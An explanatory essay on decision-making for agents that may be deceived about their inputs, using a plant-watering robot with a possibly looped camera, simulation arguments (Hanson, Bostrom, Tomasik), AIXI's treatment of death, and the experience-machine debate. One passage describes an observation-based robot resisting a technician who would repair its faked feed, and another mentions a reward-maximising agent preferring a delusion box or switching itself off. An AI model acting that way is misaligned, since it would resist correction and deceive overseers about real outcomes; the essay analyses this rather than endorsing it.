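If the robot's feed is genuine, a green picture means a healthy plant, which is worth 1. If the feed is a loop, the plant is healthy on half the days, so the picture is worth 0.5. On day 44, the probability that the feed is genuine is 0.49, so a green picture is worth 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745. It was worth 0.96 on day 20 and will be worth 0.58 on day 60. A robot with an observation-based utility that counts green pictures would value it at 1 on all of these days, because the picture is just as green if the feed is a loop.

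A brown picture can be better news than a green one. It means that the plant is sick today, but it also rules out the loop, which raises the expected utility of each later day from 0.70 to 0.9. If the 44th picture is brown instead of green, the robot's expected utility is 0.745 lower today and about 0.2 higher on each later day. If the robot can't repair the camera and has at least four more days ahead, its total expected utility is higher after the brown picture.

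The same rule applies to past days. Suppose the robot has kept a running total, crediting each green picture with what it seemed to be worth at the time. After 44 days the total is 40.5. But if the feed is a loop, it has been one from the start, and the plant was healthy on only about 22 of those days. The robot should revise the total to 0.49 × 44 + 0.51 × 22 = 32.8.

This revision makes no difference to most choices. When utility is a sum over days, the past contributes the same amount whatever the robot does next, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The revision matters when the value of the next action depends on the total so far. If the owner wants 40 healthy days and the robot may stop after that, a robot that trusts its running total will stop on day 44, but one that revises the total will keep watering because it gives only about a 49% chance that the plant has had its 40 days.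 The past also matters if the robot chose its watering schedule because the pictures stayed green. Under the loop, they would have stayed green with any schedule, so the robot has less reason to think that this one works.

### What repairing and checking the camera are worth

Suppose a technician can restore the genuine feed if there is a loop, and will change nothing if there isn't. Restoring the feed would let the robot see the plant again, which would raise the share of healthy days from 50% to 90%. With a 51% chance of a loop, the repair is worth 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204 a day to a robot with a state-based utility.

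The same repair would make an observation-based robot worse off, because its pictures would be green on 90% of days instead of all of them. Its expected loss is 0.51 × 0.1 = 0.051 a day. It would therefore resist the technician, and it would give up more to keep him away as it became surer that its feed was false.

The state-based robot may benefit from checking the feed before it pays for a repair. Suppose that ten days remain and the technician's visit costs as much as one healthy day is worth. If there is a loop, the repair gains four healthy days, or three after subtracting the cost of the visit. If there is no loop, the robot loses the equivalent of one healthy day. Without a check, the robot should call the technician if 4p > 1, where p is the probability of a loop. The table shows how much value an always-correct check would add.

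| Probability of a loop | Best choice without a check | Value of a check, in healthy days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Leave the camera alone | 0.03 |
| 8% | Leave the camera alone | 0.24 |
| 25% | Either | 0.75 |
| 51% | Call the technician | 0.49 |
| 85% | Call the technician | 0.15 |

A check is most useful when the robot is undecided about the repair. When the robot is almost sure either way, the check will rarely change what it does. The check is useless to the observation-based robot at any probability, because no result would lead it to call the technician.

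Tests of whether an experience is real can give the wrong answer. In the comments on *should i try to fly just on off chance* (2013), a blog post about dreams, a reader recommends looking at a clock, looking away, and looking back, because in a dream the time will have changed or be impossible to read. The reply is that such tests should affect people's confidence that they are awake, but most people who use them trust them too much, and the tests aren't statistically independent.

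The robot has the same problem when it holds its arm in front of the lens. Suppose one forger in ten can make the arm appear in the loop. If the robot sees its arm, the probability of a loop falls from 51% to 9%. If a second test were independent of the first, passing it too would lower the probability to 1%. But a forger who can fake the first test can also fake the second, so the probability stays at 9%.

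### When suspicion drops out of the decision

Suppose now that the robot suspects something worse than a loop. The garden, the camera and the watering can may all be parts of a program, and its utility counts only real plants. Let p be the probability of this spoofed case. An action a is worth R(a) if the inputs are real and S(a) if they are spoofed. The expected advantage of action a over action b is

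(1 − p) · [R(a) − R(b)] + p · [S(a) − S(b)]

If nothing the robot does in the spoofed case changes anything of value, S(a) equals S(b) and the second term is zero. The factor 1 − p shrinks the advantage but can't reverse it as long as p is less than 1, so the robot should choose as though its inputs were real. If watering the plant adds 0.4 healthy days per day in a real garden, a robot that is 99% sure it is in a simulation still gains an expected 0.004 healthy days per day by watering.

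Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) quotes a version of this argument attributed to Michael Vassar. Someone who believes he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else with that belief is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right. The example doesn't quite meet the condition, because his actions also matter if he is wrong. A patient who gives orders like an emperor can harm himself and the people around him.

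In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) describes being on an airliner descending through fog and putting the chance of a fatal crash at about one in a million. He then remembers that he gives about one chance in a thousand to being in a short-lived simulation. By his estimates, he is therefore at least ten times as likely to die today because the simulation ends as because the plane crashes. This greatly increases his estimate of the danger, but he has no reason to act differently, because nothing he could do in his seat would help in either case.

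If two actions are equally good when the inputs are real, the agent should choose the one that does better when they are spoofed, however improbable spoofing is. Schwitzgebel imagines a prisoner strapped to a chair as the executioner approaches. Since nothing will save him if he is awake, he may as well try to imagine the executioner turning into a dog, which might work if he is dreaming. If he had any real chance of escape, he would do better to take it.

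An agent can ignore its suspicion only if S(a) = S(b) holds for whole plans, not just for the next action. A robot that suspects its camera feed is looped can't ignore the suspicion, because checking the camera could lead to a repair, even though the check has no value in itself. If the robot could do nothing useful after learning that it was in a simulation, it shouldn't use any resources to find out.

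### Costs, pleasures and copies

The result fails if an action uses up something valuable in both cases. Suppose watering uses electricity worth 0.1 healthy days, and a simulated robot uses the same amount in the outer world. The advantage of watering is then 0.4 · (1 − p) − 0.1, so the robot should stop watering once p exceeds 75%.

Schwitzgebel gives an everyday example in which he sat in his garden, deciding whether to read Borges or weed. Reading was worth 2 immediately and 1 later, while weeding was worth −1 immediately and 4 later, so both totaled 3. He then allowed a 1% chance that he was dreaming, in a brief simulation, or otherwise radically mistaken about his situation, in which case the later benefits had only a 50% chance of arriving. This reduced the value of reading to 2.995 and weeding to 2.980, so he read. The doubt favored reading because weeding takes effort immediately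 but pays off only if the world lasts. He concedes that he may have been looking for an excuse. The effect is far too small to justify spending his retirement savings.

Suspicion can affect choice more when the spoofed case offers something that real life doesn't. While he was reading about dreams, Schwitzgebel once leapt on an empty campus path to try to fly. He put the chance that he was dreaming at 0.3%, and the chance that a leap would succeed in a dream at 50%. He valued flying at 100 and a failed leap while awake at −0.1. Walking on was worth −1 in a dream and 0 while awake. On these figures, leaping has an expected value of about 0.05 and walking −0.003. The leap stops being worthwhile if the chance that he is dreaming falls below about 0.2%, so the choice depends on a difference between tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

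Experiences may also matter for their own sake. *boltzmann brain decision theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a person who might be a Boltzmann brain, one of the short-lived minds that form by chance. It divides what the person wants into goals about the world, U, and happiness, H. If the brain lasts only about ten seconds, its actions have almost no effect on the world, so that part of the spoofed case drops out. The expected utility of an action a is then

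P_B · H_B(a) + (1 − P_B) · [U(a) + H(a)]

where P_B is the probability of being a Boltzmann brain and H_B is the brain's happiness. Suppose a pleasant thought adds 1 to happiness in either case, and useful work adds 5 to U. The person should prefer the thought once P_B exceeds 80%. This assumes that a brief or simulated experience has value in itself, which is a separate question.

An agent's choice may also be linked to those of its copies. If the same program controls robots in one real garden and three simulated ones, and all four receive the same inputs, they will all water or none will. *Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) addresses such problems without first calculating how likely an agent is to be each of its copies. The robot could instead consider what would happen if all four took a given action. If only real plants count and watering is free, the suspicion that its inputs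 are false still doesn't affect its choice, because the three simulated robots' actions don't change the total value.

If watering carries a penalty of 0.1 in every garden, the robot is indifferent to watering whether it thinks of itself as one robot or as all four. As one robot with a 25% chance of being real, it expects to gain 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which equals the penalty. As all four, it gains 0.4 and incurs a total penalty of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

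Tomasik finds the same agreement when he compares two kinds of charity. Helping people and animals now does good in a real world and in a detailed simulation of one, provided that simulated beings matter. Trying to influence the far future does good only in the real world, since few simulations will run that long. He estimates how much better the second kind is with the formula

T · D / (E/N + F)

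T is how much more a unit of experience matters in the far future, for instance because it may be more intense, and Tomasik sets it at 10,000. D, the discount for how hard the far future is to influence, is 1/1,000. E/N is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term as a share of all future experience, perhaps 10⁻³⁰ or less. F is the share of future experience that belongs to simulated worlds like this one. If F were zero, influencing the far future would be at least 10³¹ times better than helping in the short term. With his guess of one in a million for F, it is only 10 million times better. Tomasik stresses that the inputs are very uncertain, and different guesses could favor short-term help.

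The two ways of counting give different answers when the agent doesn't know how many copies it has. Suppose there are either no simulations or 999,999 of them alongside the real world, with equal probability. An agent that thinks of itself as a single individual, and doesn't treat a hypothesis as more probable just because it contains more copies, has about a 50% chance of being real, so influencing the far future loses only half its expected value. An agent that thinks of itself as all its copies expects any short-term help to happen about 500,000 times, while its influence on the far future still counts only once. This is why Tomasik says his argument needs only a modest probability of simulations, such as 1% or even 0.01%. Someone who rejects counting by copies can accept all his estimates and still focus on the far future.

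*boltzmann brain decision theory* explains another way that copies can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 Boltzmann brains resemble a certain person, and 600 are happy and 400 are sad. If she cheers up, her copies are now the happy brains instead of the sad ones, but there are still only 600 happy brains. Her decision affects only brains that reach the same decision by the same reasoning and last long enough to feel its effects, which takes a second or more. If there are enough of these brains and she cares about their happiness, they can dominate her decision even if she is almost certain that she isn't one of them.

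### Hanson's advice

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argues that even the possibility of living in a simulation has practical implications. He proposes averaging over the worlds one might be in. A simulation then matters to the extent that one's actions would have different consequences there and one cares about the difference.

Hanson grants that suspecting a simulation should hardly change how people act if every simulation exactly reproduced all of human history, including its indefinite future. Only people who want to influence real history or impress real people would need to reconsider, because they could do so only through whoever was watching the simulation. But detailed simulations take a lot of resources, so Hanson expects most of them to cover a limited place and time.

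His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one visitor from the future and planned to last a single night. If the visitor leaves to explore the city, the program might erase the other guests and create people in the street instead. A simulated guest who knew this and wanted to live would try to keep the visitor at the party and make sure he enjoyed it. The guest would also have little reason to save for retirement.

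Nobody knows the details of the simulation they may be in, so Hanson looks for advice that would hold on average. He infers what future simulators might want from why people make simulations and stories today, and suspects that most simulations will be for entertainment.

| Advice | What it assumes about simulations |
|---|---|
| Live more for today | Few of them run through all of human history |
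| Care less about distant people | Those people are crude programs or old recordings |
| Make the world look likely to become rich | Simulators prefer worlds that resemble their own past |
| Take part in pivotal events, and keep them going | Simulators are most interested in such events |
| Be entertaining | Simulators drop people and worlds that bore them |
| Keep famous people happy and interested | Visitors from the future often play famous people |
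| Live a praiseworthy life | Simulators reward and punish people for how they live |

The obvious weakness is that the advice depends on the motives of unknown simulators. In a mailing-list message, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) quotes this objection from Hal Finney, who had counted 21 "ifs" in Hanson's essay. In another message, Hanson quotes Mark Walker's argument that if simulators want to study people who don't know they are simulated, and end a simulation when its inhabitants find out, the inhabitants should act as if they were not in one. Hanson's essay covers this possibility but adds that if many people in the simulators' own past thought they were probably simulated, a world in which too few people think so might also be at risk.

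The argument for living for today assumes, as Hanson wrote, that any one simulation is very unlikely to continue until its inhabitants create large simulations of their own. Robert Bradbury replied that simulators might want to learn how many civilisations get that far, or how civilisations collapse, and would then have a reason to let the simulations run.

Opposite possible motives can cancel each other out. Schwitzgebel considers a god who damns people for trying to fly, and gives equal weight to a god who rewards them for it. He takes the possibility of dreaming more seriously because he has positive reasons to believe in dreams. Hanson's analogy with present-day entertainment is also a positive reason, but a weak one, since it depends on people with very different technology and perhaps very different desires sharing the tastes of today's audiences.

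Of Robin Hanson's advice for people who may be living in a simulation, "live more for today" has the best support, because it depends mainly on how much computing simulations require and much less on the simulators' tastes. It should change choices only slightly unless a simulation is quite probable. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the world is a simulation that will end within ten years should value a benefit due in ten years about 1% less.

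The case for caring less about other people is much weaker. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) considers simulations that contain only one real mind. Most simulated people would be in such simulations only if these simulations were about 100 billion times as common as simulations of all humanity. If the other people are fully simulated, Tomasik's reasoning supports helping them now. Bostrom also thinks the overall implications of living in a simulation are "not all that radical". Because people know so little about their simulators, ordinary study of the observable world is the best guide to how a simulation works.

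### When the observations stop

An agent inside a simulation stops receiving observations if the simulation ends, just as a robot does when someone switches it off. To compare such a future with others, an agent has to give it a value.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, already considers such futures, because some of the programs among its hypotheses produce observations for a while and then produce nothing more. The probabilities it gives to all the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. If green has a probability of 0.8 and brown 0.1, then 0.1 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount as the probability that the agent dies at this step:

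L(h, a) = 1 − Σₒ P(o | h, a)

AIXI's formula for value counts only the rewards the agent receives. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind acts exactly as if death were a state in which it received a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, this is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death. If all rewards are negative, death is better than staying alive, and the agent will seek death.

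Adding the same number to every reward can change whether an agent switches itself off, even though it normally makes no difference to an agent's choices. Suppose a robot with ten days left receives 1 for each day its plant is healthy and 0 for each day it is sick. The robot expects a total of 9 if it keeps working and 0 if it switches itself off. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, a healthy plant still earns 1 more than a sick one, but working is now worth −1 and switching off is still worth 0, so the robot will switch itself off.

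An agent that has to learn about its environment has another difficulty, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose the robot believes that it either has a 10% chance of dying each day or is safe, and initially gives safety a probability of 1%. Each day it survives multiplies the odds of safety by 1/0.9, the same factor by which a green picture raises the odds of a loop, so after 44 days it will consider the two hypotheses about equally likely. If the danger is real, only about 1% of robots will survive that long, but all of them will think they have about an even chance of being safe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero on the path it actually takes, even if the true risk never falls. AIXI may still believe that some other action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it has never taken that action and survived.

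Wyeth and Hutter suggest reading the missing probability as ignorance. When a program stops making predictions, it may simply have nothing to say about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with the agent's death. On this reading, the agent considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as its incomplete prediction does. It then values a plan by its lowest expected utility over all of these distributions. This value equals a Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

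∫₀^∞ P(u ≥ b) db

where P(u ≥ b) is the probability, according to the incomplete prediction, that utility will be at least b.

The difference between readings can reverse the agent's choice. In the example, safe action 1 yields 1, and risky action 2 either yields 2 or ends the interaction. The totals of 1 and 2/3 worked out earlier assume the death reading.

On the ignorance reading, the interaction doesn't end. The agent assumes the worst about what follows, and since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst is a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. Let W be the value of always taking action 2. With probability 1/2, the agent gets 2 now, which the first step's weight of 1/2 reduces to 1, and faces the same situation again at half the weight, which is worth W/2. Otherwise it gets the worst continuation. So

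W = ½ · (1 + W/2) + ½ · 1

which gives W = 4/3. The agent now prefers action 2. The table also shows what happens if 0 is a possible reward, even though neither action ever pays it, and what happens if the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards.

| Possible rewards | Reading | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | Death or ignorance | 1 | 2/3 |
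| −2 and −1 | Death | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance | −2 | −5/3 |

On the death reading, subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the agent's choice from action 1 to action 2. On the ignorance reading, the subtraction makes no difference, but adding 0 to the list of possible rewards changes the agent's choice, even though no action ever gives a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option is to ignore the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. In this example, action 2 would then always give a reward, and taking it every time would have a value of 2.

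For a robot that cares about the plant, the natural value for the time after its observations stop depends on the plant's health, rather than being fixed at zero or the worst possible reward. Suppose the owner switches the robot off and waters the plant herself, which keeps it healthy on 95% of days. With a state-based utility, each of those days is worth 0.95, compared with 0.9 if the robot carries on, so the robot should let her switch it off. Wyeth and Hutter's general framework allows this because a designer can assign any utility to a history that stops, as long as the utility function is continuous. But the robot will never see those days, so it has to estimate their value from its model of what the owner will do.

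## Whether simulated experience is worth less

An agent that weighs hypotheses about its environment by their probabilities also needs a value for its experience under each one, including any in which the experience is simulated. The designer of the plant-watering robot can choose that value, for example by counting only real plants. People can't simply choose how much their own experience is worth. If a woman learned that her garden, her work and her friends were parts of a simulation, she might wonder whether her happy years there had been worth as much as she thought. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through a thought experiment about a machine.

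### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that he seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain. Every two years he comes out briefly to choose his next experiences from a large library, but while inside he believes they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

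The experience machine is an argument against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is true, plugging into the machine seems to be the best choice anyone could make. An agent that maximises its reward signal would plug in for the same reason it would use a delusion box.

Nozick's passage is only four paragraphs long, and Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, observes that different readers find different arguments in it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, give one of the most careful versions. In simplified form, it has five premises:

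1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only how experiences feel is good for people in itself.

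It follows that hedonism is probably false. This is an inference to the best explanation of the majority's preference, so a better explanation can undermine it. The preference alone isn't proof, since most people could value the wrong things.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines them to a world made by people, without contact with any deeper reality.

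Nozick separates these reasons by imagining further machines. A transformation machine could make someone brave and kind before he plugged in, and a result machine could produce whatever effects he would have had on the world. Nozick still finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them. He suggests that people may want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

Some of these wants can be satisfied while others are not. A gardener who waters a plant by remote control while watching looped footage of it is really watering it, but she has lost contact with the plant. In a simulation that responds to her choices, she would be acting and could show patience or carelessness, but she might have no contact with anything outside the program.

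In a second version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick describes a man who is happy because he believes that his wife is faithful, his children love him and critics admire his work. All of them are deceiving him, and he never finds out. Nozick points out that the man wants these things to be true, not just to take pleasure in them. Nozick adds that contact with reality is valuable whether or not a person wants it. He doesn't object to using the machine for a while, which might even teach people something useful for their real lives.

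### Telling people they are already inside

Surveys support the second premise less strongly than they first appear to. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. But many gave reasons unrelated to the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who chose reality had rejected some part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the scenario in such ways, compared with 39% of other people.

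De Brigard (2010) posed a more radical challenge in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the wording quoted in McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), they are told that a computer program has produced all their experiences so far, and that someone else should have been connected instead. They can go back to their real life, or stay connected and have their memory of the conversation erased.

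The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of participants chose to leave the simulation when they knew nothing about their real life. The figure was 13% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributes these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He argues that the same bias explains why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, so their refusal isn't evidence that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he restates this argument and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

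The prison result gets the most attention but is the least informative, because someone who values reality highly can still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell. The other two results come from very small groups. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports 24 students per version, so the 54% is 13 students, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The Monaco result is also hard to reconcile with hedonism if the students expected life there to be more enjoyable, because a hedonist would then have left the machine, yet half of them stayed.

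They may have stayed for the sake of the people they knew. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that returning to reality would mean losing existing relationships. A person who refuses to leave her family has a reason beyond bias towards the status quo, although she may be wrong to think her family is in the machine.

Weijers tried to design a scenario without these distortions. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked respondents which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original scenario.

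Weijers attributes 16 points of the difference of about 40 percentage points to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to making the choice for a stranger, and the last 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Status quo bias therefore seems to be real, but the last step, which targets it most directly, accounts for less than a third of the difference.

In the later study, Weijers asked 140 American adults online whether they themselves should accept a permanent place in a much more enjoyable machine, and 42% said yes. Another 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said yes. In either case, they would have no contact with these people, though the machine would simulate improved versions of them. For the first group, much of reality's appeal was apparently that their family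 and friends were still there. This fits Nozick's view better than it fits hedonism, because time with the simulated people would have felt at least as good as time with the real ones. But it also suggests that contact with reality, apart from those relationships, matters less to many people than Nozick thought.

### Two lives that feel the same

In all of these surveys except de Brigard's, the machine offers more pleasure than reality, so someone can choose it and still value being in reality. Suppose a person values his happiness in reality at 5, his happiness in the machine at 9, and being in reality at 3. He will choose the machine, because 9 is more than 5 + 3. If both lives were equally happy, he would choose reality.

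Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested this by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 respondents, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This weakness probably made little difference. When respondents explained their answers, only one of the 73 said that the choice didn't matter, and people who thought so would presumably have divided about evenly between the two answers.

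Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues that the best way to use the thought experiment is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from beginning to end, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. If the first life is better for the person living it, hedonism is false, because hedonism implies that the two are equal. Nobody in the example has to switch lives, so status quo bias has no obvious way to affect the judgment. The argument also includes no claim about what people want or would choose. Lin concludes only that the thought experiment gives some reason to reject hedonism, and doesn't think it decisively refutes the view.

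Weijers and Nicholls reply that reality is a "freebie" in this comparison, because people can choose it without giving up any pleasure. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism but gives a 1% chance to reality being worth 3 gains 0.03 on average by choosing the real life. Almost everyone should therefore choose it, however confident they are that only experience matters. Weijers and Nicholls propose asking people to rate a very happy life in the machine against a slightly happy one in reality, so that choosing reality means giving up some pleasure.

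This objection works better against choices than against judgements. A convinced hedonist can choose the real life as a precaution while believing that the two lives are equally good, just as people can accept a free lottery ticket while believing that it will lose. Lin's argument relies on the judgement that the real life is better. Rowland's survey asked what Boris should choose, so it can't fully separate choices from judgements, but most respondents explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself.

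There are two other ways to explain the judgement away. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it contributes something to the world, and mistake this for a benefit to the person living it. This mistake is easy to make, and telling respondents to ignore other people may not prevent it. Matthew Silverstein argues that people come to want contact with reality because it has usually brought them pleasure. Lin replies that even if this were true, it wouldn't support hedonism, because the fact that a desire came from pleasure doesn't show that pleasure is the only thing worth having.

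These comparisons are good evidence that most people think reality adds something to a life, but they provide little evidence of how much it adds. An agent would need to know that to compare a real experience with a better simulated one. Weijers's surveys are more useful for this purpose, and they suggest that people differ widely.

### Chalmers on lifelong simulations

Nozick asked whether life in the experience machine would be as good as a real one, but not whether the machine's experiences might themselves make up a real world. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that many simulations are real worlds. According to his essay "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003) and his book *Reality+* (2022), a person who has always lived in a simulation isn't deceived about the tables and trees around her, because they exist, though they are ultimately made of computation.

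Chalmers breaks the hypothesis of a lifelong simulation into three claims:

- Physical processes rest on computation, much as tables rest on atoms.
- Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
- People's minds are also outside physical space and time, but receive perceptions from the physical world and act on it.

None of these claims implies that there are no tables. If physicists discovered that the smallest particles consisted of bits, they would conclude that tables were made of bits. Many religious people already believe something like the second claim, and Descartes believed something like the third. Chalmers argues that a lifelong simulation is a world in which all three are true. Someone in such a world would be wrong about a few deep matters, such as where her thinking takes place, but right that the plant on her windowsill is green.

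In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that Nozick's reasons for refusing the experience machine don't all apply to simulations. The machine follows a program chosen in advance, whereas people in a virtual world can make their own choices, form friendships with each other and accomplish things. Nor does he think an artificial setting makes a life much worse, since many people already live in cities, which are artificial too. In his view, life in a virtual world can in principle be as valuable as life outside one. In 1989, Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone coordinated parts of the same illusion, and found it less objectionable than a private one but still objectionable.

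Chalmers's argument assumes that a physical object is whatever has the right pattern of causes and effects. Critics can deny this. John Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. He was writing about whether computers can think, but the remark applies here too. A defender of Chalmers can answer that simulated rain does drench the people in the simulation. A critic who thinks real water needs more than the right causes and effects will say that nothing in the simulation is wet. No observation from inside could settle this, because both sides expect the inhabitants to have the same experiences.

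A second difficulty is that a simulated friend who feels nothing is not a real friend, even if a simulated table is a real table. The argument about tables doesn't show that the other inhabitants of the simulation are conscious. If they aren't, a woman who believes that her friends love her is as badly mistaken as Nozick's deceived husband. If they are, her friendships can be real even though she lives in a simulation.

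The argument also has a limited scope, because Chalmers distinguishes a lifelong simulation from one that a person has entered recently. If someone moved the woman into a simulation last night while she slept, her word "garden" still refers to the garden outside the simulation, where she learned the word. When she thinks that her garden is in bloom, she is thinking about a place she can no longer see, and she may be wrong. After enough years inside, her words may come to refer to the simulated things around her.

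Nozick's machine is a recent simulation in this sense. Its user enters partway through his life, forgets doing so, and believes he is still among the people he has always known. Chalmers's argument doesn't imply that this belief is true. De Brigard's students, by contrast, had to imagine that all their experiences came from the program. By Chalmers's reasoning, they were choosing between two real worlds, one of which might contain everyone they loved, so a decision to stay doesn't show that they didn't care about reality. But the story called the other option their "real life", so it is hard to know how they understood the choice.

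A looped camera differs from a simulation because its recording stays the same whatever the gardener does, whereas a simulated plant grows when she waters it and wilts when she doesn't. Nothing in the recording behaves like a plant, so her belief that her plant is healthy is about the one in the pot, and it is false if that plant is dead.

An artificial agent and its designer may mean different things by the same word. Suppose a robot has spent its whole existence in a simulated garden. By Chalmers's reasoning, its concept of a plant refers to simulated plants, so it can succeed at keeping plants healthy. But if its designer wanted it to care for the plants in her own garden, it has achieved nothing she cares about, even though its beliefs are true. A designer who accepts Chalmers's view therefore still has to decide which plants should count in the robot's utility function.

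### How much value survives

Suppose the woman in the simulated garden learns that it is simulated. The table shows what she should conclude about the value of her past years under each of five views, in two cases. In the first, she has always lived with other conscious people in a simulation that responds to her choices. In the second, she is alone in Nozick's machine, which she entered some time ago but does not remember entering.

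| What makes a life good | Lifelong shared simulation | Nozick's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only how it feels | All the value survives | All the value survives |
| Pleasure, action, character and contact with reality (Nozick) | The pleasure survives, with some of the rest | Little more than the pleasure survives |
| Getting what one wants | Depends on whether she wanted these things or things outside | Little survives, unless she wanted only the experiences |
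| Real relationships and achievements, with Chalmers's view of simulations | All or nearly all the value survives | Little more than the pleasure survives |
| Only effects on the outer world | Nothing survives, apart from any such effects | Nothing survives, apart from any such effects |

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether the third view avoids Nozick's objection just because most people want more than pleasant experiences. The view implies that the minority who do want to plug in would live well in the machine, which most people who reject the machine would presumably find hard to accept.

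None of these views gives an exact figure for the value of pleasure compared with everything else. Suppose the woman thinks 60% of a good day's value comes from how it feels, and that only this part would survive if the day were simulated. With a 1% chance of simulation, she should value the day at 99.6% of its full worth, while someone who cares only about the outer world would value it at 99%. With a 50% chance, these figures fall to 80% and 50%, and if simulation is certain, they fall to 60% and 0%. A hedonist would value the day at 100% in all three cases.

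## Hypotheses in which someone simulates the agent to influence it

The plant-watering robot could ignore its suspicion that its garden was part of a program, as long as nothing it did in the program changed anything of value. A simulator who wants to influence the robot can make its actions matter by rewarding one choice and punishing another. Whether this should worry an agent depends partly on how likely it is that someone is simulating it.

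### The simulation argument

Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* is the best-known attempt to estimate that probability. He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail. He argues that a "posthuman" civilisation, one with most of the technology that known physics allows, could run "ancestor simulations" of the entire mental history of humankind. His rough estimate is that each would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run one of these simulations in a second with a millionth of its capacity.

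Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = f_P · f_I · N / (f_P · f_I · N + 1)

If 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those are interested, and each of these runs a million simulations, then f_P · f_I · N is 100 and 99% of such people are simulated. Because N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

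1. Almost no civilisations become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He doesn't claim to know which, and suggests dividing one's confidence roughly equally among the three.

The third possibility is about people in general, and Bostrom uses an indifference principle to apply it to individuals. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and someone has no information about whether her own experiences are more or less likely than others to be simulated, she should assign probability x to being in a simulation. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that a fraction x of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Without a test, each person should assign probability x to carrying it. He adds that if almost everyone were simulated and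 everyone bet according to this principle, almost everyone would win.

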